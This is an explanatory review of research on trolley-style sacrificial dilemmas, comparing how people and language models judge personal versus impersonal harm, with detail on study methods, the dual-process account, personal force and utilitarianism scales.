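# How language models and people judge utilitarian dilemmas, and how both respond to personal harm

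## Sacrificial dilemmas and how people and models are asked about them

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one or a few people would prevent greater harm to more people. Two such cases dominate the research. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the trolley is also heading for five people, but you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a large stranger. The only way to save the five is to push him off, which will kill him but stop the trolley. People are much more willing to approve of throwing the switch than of pushing the stranger, even though one person dies and five are saved in both cases.

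Researchers now put the same cases to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, gave 60 short scenarios to 30 people and two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 family, and found that both people and models tended to reject the harder sacrifices. The models' answers depended more than people's on whether the harm was personal or impersonal. Harm is personal when the agent does it directly to a particular victim, such as by pushing them, and impersonal when the agent does it by, for example, pulling a lever. Both models date from 2022 and OpenAI has since withdrawn them, so the finding may not hold for later models.

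A utilitarian answer approves the sacrifice, such as throwing the switch or pushing the man. The name comes from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, counting each person equally. A non-utilitarian answer rejects the sacrifice, for whatever reason. A deontological answer is a non-utilitarian answer based on a duty or rule, such as a rule against killing, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. Refusing to push the man because killing an innocent person is wrong is deontological, but refusing because the idea is disgusting, or because one body might not stop a trolley, is only non-utilitarian. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) make the same distinction in *A moral Turing test*, the journal version of their paper.

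A "yes" is also ambiguous, because approving of throwing the switch doesn't commit a person to utilitarianism. Someone who believes firmly in duties can still approve, because the one person on the side track dies as a side effect of saving the five, whereas the footbridge plan works only by using the stranger's body.

### How people answer

The largest survey, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), analysed the answers of 70,000 visitors to Moral Machine, a website for studying the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered the older trolley cases. Visitors saw each case as a pair of captioned pictures, in one of ten languages, and chose what "the man in blue" should do. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. These are endorsement rates, the share of answers that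 approve the proposed action. The personal–impersonal gap is the rate for the impersonal case (switch) minus the rate for the personal case (footbridge), here 30 percentage points.

Visitors also judged a third case, the loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five, so that only the one person's body stops the trolley from reaching them. Nobody has to touch the victim, but the victim's death is now the means of saving the five. Approval was 72%, between the other two cases. In all 42 countries, approval was highest for the switch and lowest for the footbridge. Approval levels varied considerably between countries, and the drop from loop to footbridge varied more than the drop from switch to loop.

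Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who filled in an optional questionnaire, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education, so the sample was not representative. This may partly explain why the footbridge figure is so high. Awad and colleagues point to evidence that approval of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990, though they acknowledge that other features of their sample could be the reason.

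A much smaller and more controlled study gives lower rates. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 in Japan, one person at a time. Participants read each case aloud and rated the sacrifice on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". The researchers counted the top three points as approval. On that count 64.61% approved in the switch case and 26.92% in the footbridge case, a gap of about 38 points, and the two age groups did not differ significantly on either. (The study was about whether arguments written by ChatGPT could change people's minds. These are the answers people gave before they saw any.)

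Approval of the push is 51% among the website's visitors and 27% among the Japanese participants. Country probably accounts for some of this gap, since Japan was among the Eastern countries least willing to sacrifice in the Moral Machine data. The samples also differ in age and in how the researchers recruited them, and "what should the man do?" is a different question from "is it appropriate?". We can't tell from these two studies how much each difference contributes. A model that approved the push in 40% of its answers would therefore look less utilitarian than the website's visitors and more utilitarian than the Japanese participants. Which of the two cases people approve of more is a reliable baseline for models, but the level of approval is a poor one unless the people and the model faced the same question.

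### The dual-process account

Joshua Greene's dual-process account is the most influential explanation in psychology of why people judge pushing a man to his death to be so much worse than throwing a switch. It holds that two kinds of mental process affect moral judgement. One is a quick, effortless emotional reaction against direct harm. The other is slow, effortful, conscious reasoning that weighs harms against benefits and so favours the better outcome. On this account, the thought of pushing the man triggers a strong emotional reaction that most people never override. The thought of throwing the switch triggers a weak reaction or none, so people decide by comparing the outcomes.

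The account began with brain imaging. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) reports two experiments that Greene and four colleagues ran at Princeton. In each, nine people judged 60 dilemmas in a scanner that tracks blood flow as a proxy for brain activity. Some of the dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to take the bus or the train. Two coders sorted the rest into personal and impersonal, by criteria that researchers have argued about since. The personal set included the footbridge, taking one person's organs to give to five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal set included the switch, but also whether to keep the money in a lost wallet, which isn't a sacrificial dilemma.

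Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier imaging had linked to emotion, such as the medial frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate, and less in areas linked to working memory. The second experiment also timed the answers, and people took longer to call the act in a personal dilemma "appropriate" than "inappropriate". The other dilemmas showed no such difference. Greene had predicted this by analogy with the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the green ink of the word "red" because they can't help reading the word. On this view, someone who approves of the push has to overcome an emotional reaction against it.

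The account's claim about deliberation relies on a follow-up study from Greene's group, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004). It focused on hard personal dilemmas, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save a large group of townspeople. Hard dilemmas produced more activity than easy ones in the anterior cingulate cortex, which the group interpreted as a sign of conflict between responses. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with abstract reasoning and self-control, was more active when people approved the sacrifice than when they rejected it.

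These scans support the account less than they first appear to. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the 2001 scans showed differences between kinds of dilemma, not between people who said yes and people who said no, which is the difference that the theory of two competing processes is about. The brain areas involved also have many functions, so activity in one of them is weak evidence that a person is feeling an emotion or reasoning. In the 2004 data, activity in an area that the group had tied to emotion also predicted utilitarian answers. The group acknowledged that this was a problem for any simple pairing of utilitarian judgement with cognition and non-utilitarian judgement with emotion.

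The imaging results can also be read another way. *On the Wrong Track*, a 2012 paper, describes an experiment that added dilemmas in which the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one, such as refusing to tell a lie that would prevent harm. Brain activity was very similar when people approved the push and when they refused to lie, although the first answer is utilitarian and the second is deontological. Both answers go against most people's first reaction, so the scans may have been picking up the effort of giving a counterintuitive answer, whether or not it was utilitarian.

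A more damaging objection is that deliberation seems to have little effect on how often people give utilitarian answers. If deliberation produces such answers, interfering with it should make them rarer and encouraging it should make them more common. To test this, psychologists have made people memorise patterns of dots while judging, tired or stressed them beforehand, hurried them, or told them to take their time and think carefully. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the predicted direction but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). For an endorsement rate of 50%, that is a shift of two or three percentage points. When Rehren corrected for the likelihood that journals had not published small studies with unwelcome results,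 the estimate fell to −0.02. Studies that used only personal dilemmas, where the account predicts the largest effect, averaged 0.03.

A defender can reply that many of the manipulations may have failed to change how hard people thought. This reply has some support, since the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant among studies that checked and found that their manipulation had worked. But 0.11 is still small for a process that is supposed to decide between letting five people die and killing one, and some experiments found the opposite effect. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, from 2025, people under a heavy mental load made more utilitarian choices in dilemmas that called for action. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, adds that the field has tended to cite the supportive studies and leave out the others.

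On balance, one half of the account is better supported than the other. The claim that most people recoil from the push and mostly stick with that reaction fits the answers they give, and the imaging is at least compatible with it. A fair number of experiments have tested whether thinking longer makes people approve of the push, and most have not found that it does.

### What a model's answer is

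A person in one of these studies reads a case and gives an answer. A model produces its answer differently, and the way it does so determines what a figure such as "the model approved in 77% of cases" can mean.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The answer is therefore a sample, and it can differ each time the question is asked. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% after the footbridge question, it will answer "yes" about seven times in ten. If the model writes out reasons before its verdict, each run can produce different reasons, which then affect the verdict.

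Researchers can often adjust how much a model's sampled replies vary with a setting called temperature, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. At 0.7, the setting Garcia and colleagues used, a 70–30 split becomes roughly 77–23. At 0.2 it becomes about 99–1, and at zero the software takes the most likely token, so the replies hardly vary. In this example, lowering the temperature raises the endorsement rate from 70% to nearly 100% without changing the model. Not every model offers the setting. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, accepted only the default.

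To measure how often a model gives a particular answer, researchers ask it the same question repeatedly. Each request is a call, in which a program sends the question and settings to the company's servers and gets one reply back. Garcia and colleagues made 30 calls per scenario to each model, to match their 30 human participants, and chose a temperature of 0.7 to keep the replies about as varied as people's. The match is a little misleading, because the 30 people have different upbringings and convictions and can roughly represent other people like them, while all 30 calls go to one model with the same learned parameters. Normally no call has access to the others, so the procedure is more like asking one person 30 times and wiping their memory in between.

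Making more calls gives a more precise estimate, but only of how that model, at that temperature, responds to that wording. With 30 calls, a measured rate of 77% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and with 3,000 calls the margin shrinks to 1.5. Another model, or the same model given a rephrased question, might respond quite differently. Treating calls as participants also distorts some standard statistics. A common measure of effect size divides the difference between two conditions by the spread among respondents. Calls to a single model may vary very little, which would make this measure very large even when the difference in percentage points is ordinary.

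The probabilities come from two stages of training. A model first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it further, typically by having people or other models rate its replies and making the preferred kinds of reply more likely. This second stage, called post-training, shapes how the model answers, how it treats talk of harm, and which questions it declines. A model's "no" to the footbridge case may therefore reflect both the moral opinions in its training text and what its developer rewarded, and one can't tell from the answer alone how much each contributed. Garcia and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning towards socially accepted replies made the answers of text-davinci-003, the newer of their two models, less diverse, but they did not test this.

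Post-training is also the main source of refusals, replies in which the model declines to judge. A "no" is a judgement, so it is not a refusal in this sense, although the 2026 paper uses "refusals" for people's "no" answers. Replies that discuss both sides and never commit are similar to refusals. Garcia and colleagues removed every answer from which they could not extract a yes or a no, such as "it depends". They removed 58 of the 3,600 answers in the set that paired people with the older model, text-davinci-002, and 180 of the 3,600 in the set with text-davinci-003. The same 30 people supplied the human half of both sets, so the extra 122 presumably came from the newer model.

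Losses on that scale matter little, but when a model often refuses to answer, the way researchers count refusals can determine the result. Suppose a model is asked about an impersonal case 100 times and gives 60 approvals and 40 rejections. It is then asked about a personal case 100 times and gives 40 approvals, 30 rejections and 30 refusals. Counted over all calls, the endorsement rates are 60% and 40%, a personal–impersonal gap of 20 points. If the researcher drops the refusals, the rate for the personal case rises to 57% and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

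## What makes a harm personal

The size of a personal–impersonal gap also depends on which dilemmas count as personal. Garcia and colleagues took their scenarios from the sets that Greene's group had built for its brain scans. In Greene's 2001 study, a moral dilemma was personal if the proposed action met all three of these conditions:

- It could "reasonably be expected to lead to serious bodily harm".
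- The harm would fall on a particular person, or on one or more members of a particular group.
- The harm would not come from "deflecting an existing threat onto a different party".

Every other moral dilemma counted as impersonal.

The switch case meets the first two conditions, since the person on the side track is a particular person and will die. It fails the last because the trolley was already going to kill someone and the switch only changes whom, so the case is impersonal. The footbridge case is personal because the stranger was in no danger until somebody pushed him. The transplant case, in which a surgeon kills one person and uses his organs to save five others, is also personal. The surgeon creates a new threat to the donor instead of redirecting the organ failure that is killing the five.

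The last condition reflects Greene's distinction between "editing" a harm, as a person does by diverting a trolley, and "authoring" one, as a person does by pushing a man. Greene expected authored harms to provoke more emotion. He expected the same of harms whose victim is "on stage", which is why the victim must be a particular person.

The conditions don't require touching, pushing or being nearby. Opening a trapdoor under the stranger from a control room a mile away would count as personal, and so would posting poison to a particular neighbour. Later researchers often use "personal" more loosely. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) describes personal dilemmas as involving direct, emotionally charged harm, and Garcia and colleagues describe them as directly involving the participant.

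The impersonal set is varied because a dilemma needed to fail only one condition to be included. Keeping the money from a lost wallet counted as impersonal because it causes no bodily harm. Voting for a policy that will cause more deaths than its alternatives also counted, presumably because its victims aren't specific people.

Greene called the definition a "first cut" in 2001. Greene (2009) explained in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that scanner data were too noisy to compare only two dilemmas, so the group needed one set of cases like the footbridge and another like the switch. To build these sets, the group had to guess which features mattered.

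### Pushing, touching and using

The footbridge case differs from the switch case in at least five ways. On the footbridge, the agent stands next to the victim, touches him, moves him with muscular force, uses the victim's body to stop the trolley, and creates a new threat instead of redirecting an old one. We can't tell from comparing the two cases which of these differences people are reacting to.

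In 2006 the psychologists Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser tried to separate some of these factors, using dilemmas that varied whether the agent acts or lets something happen, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent touches the victim. All three seemed to matter. But in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues suspected that the effect of touching was due to what they called personal force. An agent applies personal force when the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim, whether through the hands or through a rigid object such as a pole. Shooting someone or releasing a lever to drop a weight on them doesn't count, because an explosion drives the bullet and gravity pulls the weight down.

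Researchers recruited 468 people in public places in New York and Boston and had each read one of four versions of the footbridge case. In all four, a bystander can stop the trolley by making a workman with a heavy backpack fall onto the track. The bystander either pushes him by hand, pushes him with a pole, opens a trapdoor with a nearby switch, or opens it with a distant switch. People rated how morally acceptable this was on a nine-point scale. The two trapdoor versions got similar ratings, so standing near the victim made no detectable difference. Ratings for pushing by hand and pushing with the pole did not differ significantly, so touching the victim made no detectable difference either. But people rated pushing with the pole as less acceptable than opening the trapdoor from the same spot, by 0.40 standard deviations.

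A second story gave the same result, though with only 91 people. In it, a speedboat has to lose weight to save five drowning swimmers, and one passenger can't swim. People rated actions on a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. Pushing the passenger out by hand averaged 2.28, pushing him out with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he tumbled off the back 3.3.

In every footbridge version the workman's body is what stops the trolley, so his death is part of the plan. To find out whether this matters, Greene and colleagues gave 366 people one of four cases:

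- **Loop:** Joe diverts the trolley onto a side track that leads back to the five, and a man's body stops it. The man is a means, and Joe uses no personal force.
- **Loop with weight:** A heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley. He dies as a side effect, again without personal force.
- **Collision:** Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch in time, and knocks a man off it on the way. There is personal force, but the harm is a side effect.
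- **Push past:** Joe has to push the man out of the way to get to the switch. There is personal force, and the push is a necessary part of the plan.

People rated pushing past the man lower than each of the other three, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. So people judged knocking a man to his death because he happened to be in the way no worse than killing him with a switch, despite the contact and the force. The 2001 definition would class the collision as personal, which suggests that it does not separate personal from impersonal harms correctly.

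The group also reclassified 19 dilemmas from the 2006 study, all about actions rather than omissions. The average ratings below use the same seven-point scale as the speedboat case.

| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 (6 dilemmas) | 3.58 (5 dilemmas) |
| Personal force | 4.53 (5 dilemmas) | 2.92 (3 dilemmas) |

When the harm was a means, personal force lowered the rating by 0.66 points. When it was a side effect, the rating was 0.28 points higher with force, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of force depends on whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The lowest average comes from only three dilemmas, so I wouldn't put much weight on its exact value.

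The two datasets conflict on whether using someone as a means matters when nobody pushes. It made no difference in the loop cases, but it lowered ratings by 0.67 points in the 2006 data. Some earlier studies did find a difference between the loop cases, but their wording was flawed because it called the victim a "heavy object" in the plain loop and not in the version with the weight. More recently, *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) found that personal force and the difference between means and side effect both influenced people's judgements. It also cites a 2017 meta-analysis that found only a small effect of means, which depended on personal force. People probably mind somewhat when an agent uses a person as a means, and a good deal more when the agent does it by force.

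Force alone can't explain the scores, though. The trapdoor versions involve no force, yet they scored about 5 out of 9, roughly the same as the version that involves pushing past the man to reach the switch. Greene and colleagues speculate that dropping someone onto a track is an additional intended harm, and that shoving a man aside is less bad than using his body to stop the trolley.

The philosopher Peter Railton devised cases in which physical force doesn't seem to determine people's judgments. In one, you are getting off a bus and can push a large man onto an approaching suicide bomber, which kills both but saves five passengers. In another, you can beckon to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. Railton's respondents judged the push much as they judged the switch case, but rejected the beckoning. A pilot study by McHugh and colleagues found a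 confound that had probably influenced these results, so the figures are unreliable. Still, many people would find it repugnant to beckon a man to his death, even though this involves no pushing.

Practical doubts may also lower approval of the push. A switch will probably work, but it's hard to believe that one man's body would stop a trolley. Greene and colleagues asked people how they thought the plan to stop the trolley would turn out in real life, and those who expected it to go worse than described gave it lower ratings. The effect of personal force remained after the researchers controlled for these expectations. The researchers note that people may have invented the doubts afterwards to justify their answers.

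The 2009 experiments did not vary the other factor in the 2006 study, whether the agent acts or lets something happen. In both the switch and footbridge cases, rejecting the sacrifice also means doing nothing, so someone who is reluctant to intervene in anything gives the same answer as someone who objects to killing. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews the CNI model, which separately estimates how sensitive people are to consequences, how sensitive they are to moral norms, and how much they prefer inaction regardless of either.

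Even a well-controlled difference in approval leaves open what changed in the person. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, from 2020, discusses a driver who can swerve either straight into an old lady or into a scaffold that collapses and kills her. If people approve less of the direct hit, they may object to it more strongly, or feel less drawn to the benefits of swerving, or both. (The study calls the direct hit personal, although the car's engine supplies the force. It would not count as personal force on the 2009 definition.)

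### The same test in 45 countries

Most of the evidence for the interaction came from Western countries. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, with 27,502 people in 45 countries grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. They fixed their hypotheses and main exclusion rules in advance. The rules removed 80.6% of the sample from the main analysis. The most common reason for exclusion was already knowing dilemmas of this kind, as 52.7% of participants did. That left 1,569 people for the trolley test of personal force.

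Personal force lowered acceptability in all three clusters. On a nine-point scale, the drop in the trolley case was 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. In the speedboat case, it was 1.18, 0.72 and 0.51, respectively. Adding back the participants excluded for already knowing the dilemmas did not change the conclusion. Bago and colleagues conclude that the effect is culturally universal, which is a little strong for a comparison of three clusters, one of which had only 381 people in the main trolley analysis. But the effect is clearly not limited to the United States.

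The interaction with intention is less certain. The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which give how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. They treated a factor above 10 as strong evidence. For the interaction in the trolley cases, the Bayes factor was about 150 billion in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern. Adding back the people who knew the dilemmas raised the Southern figure to about 3 million, but the Eastern one only to 2.9. A factor that close to 1 is almost no evidence either way, so we can't tell from these data whether people in the Eastern cluster share the pattern.

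Bago and colleagues had also predicted that force and intention would matter more in collectivist cultures, where they expected guilt and shame to be stronger. They found no strong association between collectivism and people's judgements.

### Easy cases among the hard ones

Another defect of Greene's original sets was that the personal dilemmas were not matched with the impersonal ones. In some personal dilemmas the harm brought a large benefit, and in others it brought almost none.

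In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the 2001 reaction times, in which people had taken longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it. They traced the difference to a few dilemmas in which the harm had no good utilitarian justification. An example would be whether to kill a colleague because he is annoying. Almost everyone says no immediately, and these quick rejections lower the average time for all rejections.

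Suppose a person answers ten real dilemmas, saying yes to five and no to five, and takes six seconds over each. The person then answers five pointless ones, saying no to all of them in three seconds each. The average "yes" takes 6 seconds and the average "no" takes 4.5. Both answers took equally long on the real dilemmas, so the difference comes entirely from the quick "no" answers to the pointless ones.

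Greene accepted the criticism and mentioned that Liane Young had found the same problem independently. He denied that it refuted the dual-process account, which is about how people judge and doesn't depend on any particular way of sorting dilemmas. He also pointed to a 2008 experiment that used only dilemmas with a real conflict, in which a distracting task slowed people's approvals but not their rejections. This is better evidence than the 2001 timings, but it is about speed. The 68 studies that Rehren pooled suggest that such manipulations barely change how often people approve.

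McGuire's finding was about reaction times, and people's lower approval of the push doesn't depend on it. But badly matched dilemmas can distort an approval gap in the same way. Suppose people approve of 60% of impersonal sacrifices and 45% of personal ones when the benefits are comparable, a gap of 15 points. If eight pointless harms, which 5% of people approve of, are added to 12 of these personal dilemmas, average approval of the personal set falls to 29% and the gap grows to 31 points, even though nobody has become more sensitive to personal harm. Dilemmas like the lost wallet could shrink the gap by lowering approval of the impersonal set.

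One remedy is to separate the easy cases from the hard ones. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues divided personal dilemmas into low-conflict ones, on which healthy people largely agree, and high-conflict ones, on which they disagree and there is a clear utilitarian reason for the harm. The study tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion. Quinlan and Cohen report that these patients approved of more sacrifices in the high-conflict dilemmas than healthy people did. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, from 2016, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, an area best known for its role in memory, approved less often than healthy people in high-conflict dilemmas but did not differ from them on low-conflict ones. Averaging over all the personal dilemmas would have diluted this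 difference.

The split also helps clarify the phrase "morally complex". Researchers sometimes call personal dilemmas in general "complex" or "challenging", as Garcia and colleagues do with "morally challenging". But whether to kill the annoying colleague is a personal dilemma and an easy one. "Complex" could describe a dilemma that sets a serious harm against a serious benefit, one that people disagree about, or one that an individual finds hard to answer. These don't always coincide, since a population can be evenly divided on a question that each person answers instantly. Greene's group used slow answers to identify difficult cases in its 2004 scans, while Koenigs used disagreement. Disagreement seems the better criterion for comparisons with language models, because researchers can measure it in people before they show the dilemma to any model.

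Another remedy is to rewrite the dilemmas. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 of them to control for length, style and the form of the question. They also classified each dilemma by whether it involves personal force, whether the harm is intended, whether the agent also benefits, and whether the victim would have died anyway. All four factors affected people's judgements, as did interactions between them.

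### Whose action, whose relative, whose opinion

Several of these factors change at once in the crying-baby dilemma from Greene's 2001 set. Enemy soldiers will find and kill you and the people with you if your baby keeps crying, and you can prevent this only by smothering the baby. The harm is personal by Greene's definition, and it's also personal in the everyday sense because you are the agent, the victim is your child and your own life is at stake. Yet most participants approved of smothering the baby, perhaps because the soldiers would kill the baby anyway.

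"Personal" has at least three other senses unrelated to how the harm comes about. One is about who does the harm. The 2001 dilemmas put "you" on the footbridge, the 2009 ones put Joe there, and the Moral Machine website showed a man in blue. Joe's push is as personal as yours by Greene's definition, but imagining yourself pushing someone may feel quite different from imagining Joe doing it.

A harm can be impersonal even when the victim is someone close to you. For example, if the person on the side track is your brother, throwing the switch still only deflects an existing threat. Many people would refuse to do it out of loyalty to a relative, so their refusal is little evidence of their attitude to pushing someone. Similarly, Keshmirian and colleagues found that some models became more willing to favour strangers over familiar people after discussing a dilemma in a group, but that change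 is little evidence of the models' attitude to personal harm.

The question put to people also varies. In the footbridge case, "Would you push him?" is about your own conduct, while "Is it acceptable to push him?" is about what anyone may do. You might think the push is acceptable but know that you could never do it. For this reason, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) measures people's own choices separately from their judgements of social acceptability. People can also be asked for advice. *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* (2015) compared people who decided for themselves with people who advised someone else, and found that this difference in perspective affected answers to the footbridge case.

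Most of these factors can be varied one at a time. The starting point is Joe's dilemma, in which a trolley is about to kill five workmen and Joe can stop it by using his hands to push a workman with a heavy backpack off a footbridge. Is it morally acceptable for Joe to push him? Each version below differs in one respect from the version named beside it.

| Version | What changes | Compare with | Factor |
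|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Joe pushes the workman with a pole. | Original | Physical contact |
| Trapdoor | Joe presses a switch beside the workman, which opens a trapdoor under him. | Pole | Personal force |
| Cart | Joe pushes a cart off the bridge, and it sweeps the workman off too. The cart alone is heavy enough to stop the trolley. | Pole | Means or side effect |
| Faulty trapdoor | The trapdoor is about to open by itself. Joe could press a switch to keep it shut, but doesn't. | Trapdoor | Action or omission |
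| You | "You" replaces "Joe" throughout. | Original | Agent |
| Brother | The workman is Joe's brother. | Original | Victim |
| Own conduct | "Would you push him?" replaces "Is it morally acceptable for you to push him?" | You | Question |

Moving directly from the original to the trapdoor version would change both contact and force, so either could explain a fall in approval. The cart version is not a perfect comparison either, because Joe now has something else to push and the workman's backpack no longer matters. Greene's 2001 definition would class the original, pole, trapdoor and cart versions all as personal, so a study that compared only personal with impersonal dilemmas would miss every difference among them.

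## What a utilitarian answer measures

Varying a dilemma one feature at a time shows which features of a harm change people's answers, but not what the people who approve of the push care about. Psychologists have often assumed that these people care about the greater good. They reason roughly that pushing the man is right under utilitarianism, because five lives outweigh one, and wrong under most deontological theories. They conclude that a person who approves is judging as a utilitarian would, and that a person who approves in one dilemma after another has utilitarian leanings.

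People can reach the same answer for different reasons. One person may approve of the push because she wants as many people as possible to live, and another because killing a stranger doesn't bother him much and saving five seems a good enough excuse. The philosopher Guy Kahane made this objection in *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015). Approving the push only means rejecting the moral rule against killing an innocent person to help others. Utilitarians reject that rule, but egoists, who think that only their own good matters, may reject it too. Utilitarianism's core aim is to do the most good for everyone, counting a stranger in another country as much as yourself or your child. The footbridge case hardly tests that aim, since the agent gives nothing up and all six people in danger are strangers.

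*‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) reports four online studies that tested the objection, each with roughly 190 to 280 Americans. Participants judged at least four personal dilemmas, including the footbridge, before answering questions about other parts of morality. In the first study, people who approved of more sacrifices scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits (r = 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year. In the second study, people who approved of more sacrifices offered slightly less of an imaginary $100 bonus to a charity for poor countries (r = −0.12). In the third, approval was unrelated to views about helping poor people abroad or protecting future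 generations.

The fourth study used "greater good" dilemmas, in which the best outcome for everyone conflicts with a person's own interests or loyalty to family or country. In one, Albert must choose between saving his mother and saving an important peace negotiator. Overall, people's answers to these dilemmas were unrelated to their answers to the sacrificial ones. People who approved of sacrifices were slightly more impartial when the choice was between the greater good and family or country, but Kahane and colleagues attributed this to psychopathy, which may involve feeling little for family as well as for strangers.

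Approving of sacrifices was a poor guide to whether a person cared about everyone equally. There is less support for the claim that people who approve of the push are selfish, and these correlations don't show it. An r of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variation in approval, an r of −0.12 accounts for just over 1%, and the link with psychopathy disappeared in the third study.

Replying for the defenders in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018), Paul Conway, Joshua Greene and two colleagues call a judgement utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. They also found that philosophers who call themselves utilitarians or consequentialists are especially likely to approve of sacrifices. The answers therefore have some connection with the theory, but we can't infer from someone's answer that they hold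 it. Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online exchange between the two sides, agree that ordinary people rarely apply anything like a moral theory to these cases. Kahane adds that the philosophers who invented the trolley cases thought the right answers were fairly obvious and wanted a principle to explain them, not a way to sort utilitarians from deontologists.

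The defenders' definition is sensible, and it keeps the word "utilitarian" from being misleading. It also means that we cannot infer anything about a respondent's wider moral outlook from a high endorsement rate alone. The defenders' second reply relies on a different way of analysing the answers.

### Instrumental harm and impartial beneficence

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) splits utilitarian attitudes into two dimensions. Instrumental harm is willingness to harm some people when this produces a greater good. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, even when acting on it is worse for oneself or the people one is close to. A consistent utilitarian accepts both, but most people don't follow a moral theory, so they can accept one and reject the other.

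To measure the two separately, the researchers collected 94 statements from the literature and had 11 moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer, review them. The researchers then revised the list down to 77, and 960 people rated how far they agreed with each, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After looking for groups of statements that people tended to accept or reject together, the researchers kept nine, which make up the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale.

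Four of the nine items measure instrumental harm. One is that morality sometimes requires accepting the deaths of innocent bystanders as "collateral damage" when this saves a larger number of lives. The others concern harming one innocent person to help several, torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb, and briefly using political oppression to secure everyone's happiness.

The other five measure impartial beneficence. One is that "it is morally wrong to keep money that one doesn't really need" when effective charities could do a lot of good with it. Another is that you must give up your own leg if nothing else will save someone's life. The remaining three concern donating a kidney, caring about all human beings equally, and whether failing to help is as bad as doing harm.

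In a second sample of 282 people, the average was 3.31 for instrumental harm and 3.65 for impartial beneficence. Both are below the neutral midpoint of 4, so the average person mildly rejects both halves of utilitarianism. On instrumental harm, 24% scored above the midpoint, and on impartial beneficence, 35% did. Most of these people had been to college, and they all came from one website for paid tasks, but averages elsewhere seem similar. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* (2021) reports averages of 3.38 and 3.88 for 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries who filled in a Spanish version.

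The two dimensions were nearly independent. Their correlation was 0.14 across the 282 people and 0.04 in the first sample. Among 81 people who study or teach moral philosophy, it was 0.75, as you'd expect if a theory ties the two together. That figure is probably too high for philosophers in general, because Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it. A sample with many people at the extremes makes any correlation look stronger.

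People who scored higher on instrumental harm judged the sacrifice in three personal dilemmas less wrong (r = −0.32), as the scale's designers had hoped. But so did people who scored higher on impartial beneficence (r = −0.21), which fits poorly with the 2015 studies, and the two correlations did not differ significantly. Kahane and colleagues suggest that the wording might be responsible, since the new dilemmas were about what "Adam" should do and the earlier ones were about what "you" should do. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the last of the 2015 studies already had people judge whether it would be wrong for "Charlie" to push the stranger, and it found no relation to impartial concern. Approving of the push may therefore be weak evidence of impartial concern, but it can't replace a direct measure.

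### Fifteen language models on the same scale

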